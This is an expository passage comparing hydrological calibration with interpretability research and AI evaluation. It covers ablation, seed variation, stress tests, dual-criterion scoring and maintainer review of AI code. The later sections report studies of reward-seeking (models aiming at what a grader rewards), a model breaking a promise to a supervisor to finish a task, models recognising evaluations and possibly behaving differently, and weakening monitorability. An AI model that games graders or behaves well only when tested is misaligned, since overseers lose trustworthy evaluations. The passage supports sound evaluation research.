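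This matters to developers who store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads that retrieve the answer, about 55% of the loss in those heads' contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. A developer who tests such a change on a small model could wrongly conclude that it is safe for a large one.

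### Whether the network repairs itself

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these responses come from components that were already opposing the removed one, and that removing it only leaves their effect unopposed. The usual name for the responses, "self-repair", suggests instead that components react to damage.

A single removal can't test this, because it gives only two points, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied a signal gradually in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (single units in a layer) carried more than half of the verdict. For a pair of statements, one true and one false, they set the neuron's activation to

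a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint of its two normal values and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it has the value for the other statement.

They then measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed roughly a straight line,

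E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron and γ is the strength of the connection. A component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, so they increasingly supported the verdict as the main signal weakened.

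The fitted line may also explain why some backups look inactive. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes nothing at λ = 1, so removing it from the intact model has no effect. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. In a test of the intact model, the component would therefore appear dormant even though two influences on it were cancelling. This follows arithmetically from the fitted line and doesn't prove that every backup head works this way.

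Their formula also shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. During the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −2, so a value of zero corresponds to λ = −4. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the signal, but setting it to zero pushes it far beyond its normal value for a false statement.

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers picked components whose weights were linked to words about truth, so the 52 components are not a representative sample. The other removal experiments also used short, simple prompts. The leading commercial models, which are much larger and whose weights outsiders cannot inspect, may not compensate to the same degree.

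### Several explanations of one network

Interventions can rule out a wrong explanation of a network and still leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and test each one by the field's usual criteria.

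Many different explanations of the same network passed testing. Different sets of components could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network under intervention, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, to check whether exactly one of A and B is true, one algorithm can compute "A or B, but not both", and another can compute "A without B, or B without A". The first computes "A or B" as an intermediate value, and the second computes "A without B". Both give the right output for all four combinations of inputs. Intervening on the intermediate value should show which algorithm a network uses, but in the networks of Méloux and colleagues, more than one algorithm was still consistent with the results of interventions.

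This is close to equifinality, in which hydrologists have many models of a catchment they can barely observe. These researchers could see every number in the network and still had many explanations of it, so more measurements of the same kind would not have helped them.

The ambiguity matters mainly when the surviving explanations differ in what they predict for new inputs. For example, if the network tracks travel time according to one explanation and recognises familiar train problems according to another, the two will predict different answers for an unusual journey. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation, much as hydrologists add a second variable to the flow record. Nobody can list every possible explanation for a large language model, so nobody knows whether the ambiguity there is greater or smaller.

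### Which hydrological tests carry over

None of these studies was designed to test a hydrological method on a language model, so the following is an inference from comparing the two fields.

Correcting one part at a time seems to transfer best to AI systems. A researcher can set an activation exactly and rerun the network at once, but still needs to know the correct value. There is a correct value for a travel time or a taxi's position, but not for most of what people ask language models to do, such as judging whether an argument is persuasive. The researcher should also repeat the correction with later components held fixed, and again with several suspected parts changed together, because the network's response can hide the effect of a single change.

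The water balance check doesn't transfer to language models because nothing comparable to water is conserved inside them. Researchers can divide a logit into contributions that add up almost exactly, but the contributions add up in any network, whether or not the network is right.

The street-map networks would be a good place to look for true cancellation. In about 9% of cases, the probe read the wrong intersection from the network trained on shortest routes. A researcher could take the cases where the next turn was still right and copy in activations from another journey that reached the same intersection, had the same destination, and was read correctly by the probe. If the turns then got worse, later layers had probably adapted to a wrong location. If nothing changed, the probe may have been wrong, or the network may not have been using the replaced activations.

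## Judging AI systems on several criteria and under changed conditions

Most people who rely on an AI system cannot record or overwrite its activations. They see only the input, the output and perhaps some written reasoning, much as a hydrologist may have only a river's flow record. Hydrologists in that position run many parameter sets, judge the model on more than one criterion and test it in unusual weather. Each method has a counterpart that works on AI systems without access to their internals.

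### Copies that differ only in their random seed

A neural network starts training from random numbers and usually receives its training data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so training again with a different seed produces a second network from the same data, code and design. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used networks that differed only in their seeds to study what they call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This becomes a problem if those models behave differently on other kinds of data.

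The simplest case is an epidemic model with no neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference.

Suppose that β is really 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, so infections grow at 0.2 a day. A model with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5 has the same growth rate, because it overestimates both infection and recovery by 0.3 a day. The share of the population infected at the peak is

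1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

The true epidemic peaks at about 30% of the population, while the model's peaks at about 6%. D'Amour and colleagues plotted an example in which two models fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair of values that the calibration returned depended on where its search for D began. Epidemiologists use other evidence, such as data on how the virus behaves in patients, to help determine D.

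D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, and 30 copies of a larger one, BiT. The BiT copies shared their early training and differed only in the final stage. The team tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

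| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation, points | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

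The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. But pixelation also lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another, so all 50 shared that weakness. Comparing copies shows what the training data left undetermined, but not an error that every copy makes. Similarly, a compact flux map may mean only that all the accepted models share the same wrong equations.

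Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs on average, so at least one copy was wrong on each of those images. Their accuracies were still almost equal because each copy was right on some images that the other got wrong. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of the images.

The team found similar variation in language models. It trained BERT, an early language model, from five different seeds and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other jobs. Across the models, the correlation between this preference and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models with a stronger stereotype were hardly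 more accurate, so the task did not require the stereotype.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) connects underspecification to what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film with several conflicting accounts of the same event. The effect is that many models can be equally accurate while processing the data in substantially different ways. Hydrologists would recognise this as equifinality, and flux maps were designed to show these differences in internal workings.

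Later work extends the idea. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the effect partly to the information lost when the real world is represented as data. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) combines equally good models into ensembles. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines financial forecasting models that have the same error but have learned different functions. Its title suggests that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, is one influence on which function a model learns.

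Changing the seed is a much less thorough search than GLUE, which samples the whole plausible range of each parameter. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method a conservative indicator. Gikalo and colleagues, for example, found far more variation in their hybrid model when they deliberately pushed its copies apart. Agreement between copies under stress is thus only weak evidence against ambiguity. Divergence is good evidence of ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the copies contain compensating errors, because a network can score well by using a shortcut that involves no second mistake.

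### Choosing which condition to change

Suppose a language model converts units as though an hour had 66⅔ minutes. It turns 1.5 hours into 100 minutes and 60 km/h into 0.9 km a minute, the two errors in the train problem. These errors cancel whenever the time is given in hours and the speed in kilometres per hour, so the model would answer a thousand new questions of that form correctly.

| Question | Model's calculation | Model's answer, km | Right answer, km |
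|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours at 60 km/h | 100 × 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 hours at 90 km/h | 133⅓ × 1.35 | 180 | 180 |
| 1.5 hours at 1 km a minute | 100 × 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 45 minutes at 60 km/h | 45 × 0.9 | 40.5 | 45 |

The last two questions expose the error because each needs only one of the conversions. Larger numbers or longer journeys would not help, just as dry years do not expose a false leak that shrinks in proportion to the rain. The tester has to find a question that only one of the errors affects.

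D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which differ in how precisely they locate a fault:

- A stratified test scores the model separately on parts of the usual test set, such as each skin type in a set of medical photographs.
- A shifted test scores it on data that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as pixelated images.
- A contrastive test alters one feature of a single input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

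The last two train questions are contrastive tests. Each changes one unit in a question that the model answered correctly, and the direction of the error suggests which conversion is wrong. A shifted test is easier to run at scale, but a lower average score may mean only that the new questions are harder. Coron and colleagues had the same problem with dry decades, so they compared each model with a version calibrated on the dry decade itself. An AI developer can similarly train a copy of the model on the new kind of question. If the copy does much better, difficulty alone doesn't explain the original model's failure.

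D'Amour and colleagues trained 10 copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed about equally well on the usual test images but varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A clinic that buys such a system could run this test itself if it has enough labelled images from its own cameras.

### Scoring every task on both outcome and procedure

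Testers can also add a second criterion, such as whether an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) followed a required procedure. For example, an agent might need a manager's approval before it deletes files. The outcome check shows whether the right files are gone, and a procedure check shows whether the agent got approval first.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. It passes the outcome check on 160 (80%) and the procedure check on 150 (75%), for an average of 77.5%. These totals don't show how many tasks it passed on both.

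| Number of tasks | Most overlap | Results unrelated | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 150 (75%) | 120 (60%) | 110 (55%) |
| Right outcome, wrong procedure | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong outcome, right procedure | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Failed both checks | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If a is the share of tasks that pass one check and b the share that pass the other, the share passing both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. In the example, anywhere from 10 to 50 tasks could have a right outcome and a wrong procedure, and the average would be the same. A manager who approves the agent because of its 80% outcome score would want to know how many there were. An agent that passed all 200 outcome checks but only 110 procedure checks would also average 77.5%.

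The overall pass rate for each criterion becomes even less informative as criteria are added. An agent that passes each of ten checks on 90% of the tasks may pass all ten on 90% of the tasks, if the failures fall on the same tasks, or on none, if each check fails on a different tenth. The evaluator therefore has to score every task on every criterion and keep the individual results. Pool and colleagues drew a similar lesson from catchments, where a combined score allowed compromises that separate tests would have rejected.

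A procedure check finds only violations of written rules. An agent that gets every required approval but plans a journey as if an hour had 66⅔ minutes would pass both the procedure check and the outcome check whenever its errors cancel out.

### Code that passes its tests

Software provides the best evidence of how much results can differ between two criteria, because programmers routinely apply both. When someone proposes a change, called a pull request, automated tests check what the code does, and then a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the project) decides whether to accept the change.

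METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The pull requests addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests. For the main comparison, METR counted a pull request as acceptable only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would have merged it.

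The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the test score and the lower acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

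The 68% figure shows that the second criterion is not fully reliable, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that had already been judged good enough. The adjustment corrects the average for this inconsistency but cannot identify which individual rejections were mistaken. Hydrologists handle an unreliable measurement by widening the limits of acceptability. METR tried something comparable by counting a change as passing if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the gap remained similar.

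Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written. The first two are errors in what the code does that the tests missed. The third concerns readability and project standards, so the code may still work correctly. None of the three requires two errors that cancel out, so METR's gap measures how much the tests miss and is little evidence of how often errors compensate for each other.

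METR's breakdown also shows that the share of changes maintainers would merge hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, although many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poorly written code. A developer who looked only at test results would have overestimated this improvement, which barely shows in the merge rate.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Newer models have since replaced all five. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 18 larger tasks. Agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes because of missing tests, formatting problems or poor quality.

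Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found overly strict tests in only one of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, but that sample is small.

Newer benchmarks build project maintainers' standards into the score. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote coding tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a solution acceptable. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score on a list of requirements. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark also gives zero to runs flagged for consulting internet sources that contain the solution, which checks how the model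 reached its answer.

Blocking criteria work like the separate thresholds in multi-criteria calibration, but among solutions that pass all of them, a strength can still offset a weakness in the weighted score. A model that scores 45% on average may have solved 45% of the tasks perfectly or done a mediocre job on most of them. Cognition also reports the share of solutions that pass outright, which helps distinguish these cases.

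Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1. Some test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixed it in a related place. All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower than on version 1.1, and the range of their scores widened from 44–55% to 18–46%.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
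| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so the stricter criteria are only one possible reason for the drop. SWE-2 fell furthest, from third to sixth place among the eight, but it kept its lead over Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to make it (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). That lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. Cognition also developed the benchmark, but these scores suggest that it did not tune SWE-2 to the older version, because the benefit of the extra training carried over to the harder test.

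### Criteria held out of training

A held-out criterion is a check that the developer has not used to fit, train or select the model. This differs from holding out data. A developer may test a model on thousands of new coding problems, but if training rewarded code that passes tests, passing tests on the new problems is still the same criterion. A maintainer's judgement of the code would be a held-out criterion until the developer began to train on it. Similarly, Knutti argued that past warming cannot be used to verify a climate model if it was also used to choose that model.

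Using a test to choose a model, even without training on it, can make the test unsuitable as an independent check on that model. Suppose a developer tests the 50 copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs and keeps the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best copy will score about 25%, compared with an average of 19.7%. The improvement on pixelated photographs is real, but it gives little reason to expect better results on blurred ones. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the stress tests, though with 50 copies they could have missed a modest relationship. The developer still needs a different test to find out whether the chosen copy is more robust in general.

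In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This creates a further problem if the model learns what the grader rewards and aims for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model can behave identically to one that pursues the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to find a condition under which the two would behave differently.

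Their method has four steps:

1. Write realistic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

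The measure, called the grader gap, is the first copy's rate of using that style minus the second copy's. Three imaginary models illustrate it.

| What determines the model's style | Use when the grader favours it | Use when the developer favours it | Grader gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The grader's preference | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| The developer's preference | 0% | 100% | −100 |

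Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Training apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

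Checks on other models support the measure. When Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained an open model to exploit flaws in its grading, the model's grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The researchers also trained three models, each to please a particular authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority every time.

In the next test, outcome and procedure conflict by design. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. It can therefore honestly report failure or finish the task by breaking its promise. A score based only on finished tasks would reward breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the documents had taught it about the grader. A good honesty score from the late version might therefore mean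 only that the documents had taught it to expect a reward for honesty.

Reinforcement learning may not increase reward-seeking in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the increase on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this training, and did not find it. This was one attempt on one model, and Højmark and colleagues studied only one run of o3 in detail, so how often reinforcement learning has this effect remains uncertain.

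More varied training can discourage shortcuts that work in only some settings, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework describing which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, including reward-seeking.

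Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, a shortcut that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward in only 10. In both cases, doing the task as intended can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts, but so can reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Variety therefore weakens narrow shortcuts, but it doesn't favour the intended behaviour over reward-seeking. If the grader rewards the wrong thing in some of the added tasks, reward-seeking earns more in them than the intended behaviour does.

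Calibrating a catchment model on both wet and dry years has no such side effect, because the model cannot predict what the modeller will check next. The weather record may still be inaccurate.

### When a model recognises a test

A catchment model uses the same equations in a test as in a forecast, but a language model can detect from its input that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Stress tests may be especially prone to this problem because they deliberately use unusual situations, which can look artificial.

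An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

Suppose a tester runs such a model 500 times and sees no violations. If all 500 runs are representative of ordinary use, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 0.6%. But if the model raised the possibility of a test in 480 of the runs, and only the other 20 are representative, the limit rises to about 14%. Even 14% may be too low, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

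The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it might behave the same way in either case. Comparing the 480 runs with the other 20 would not settle this either, since the scenarios that look artificial may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how tempting the violation is. A better method is a contrastive test, in which the tester compares the model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test. But these signs are hard to remove, and telling the model that the situation is real may not convince it. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because models can distrust claims in their instructions.

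Whether a model recognises a test probably matters less for some errors than for others. A model that learned the wrong conversion from hours to minutes will give the same answer whether or not it expects a test. Assessments of honesty and respect for procedure are more vulnerable, because a model may be able to behave well during a test and break the rules later.

Monitoring an agent during real use avoids artificial scenarios. Developers commonly have a second AI system review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's account, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
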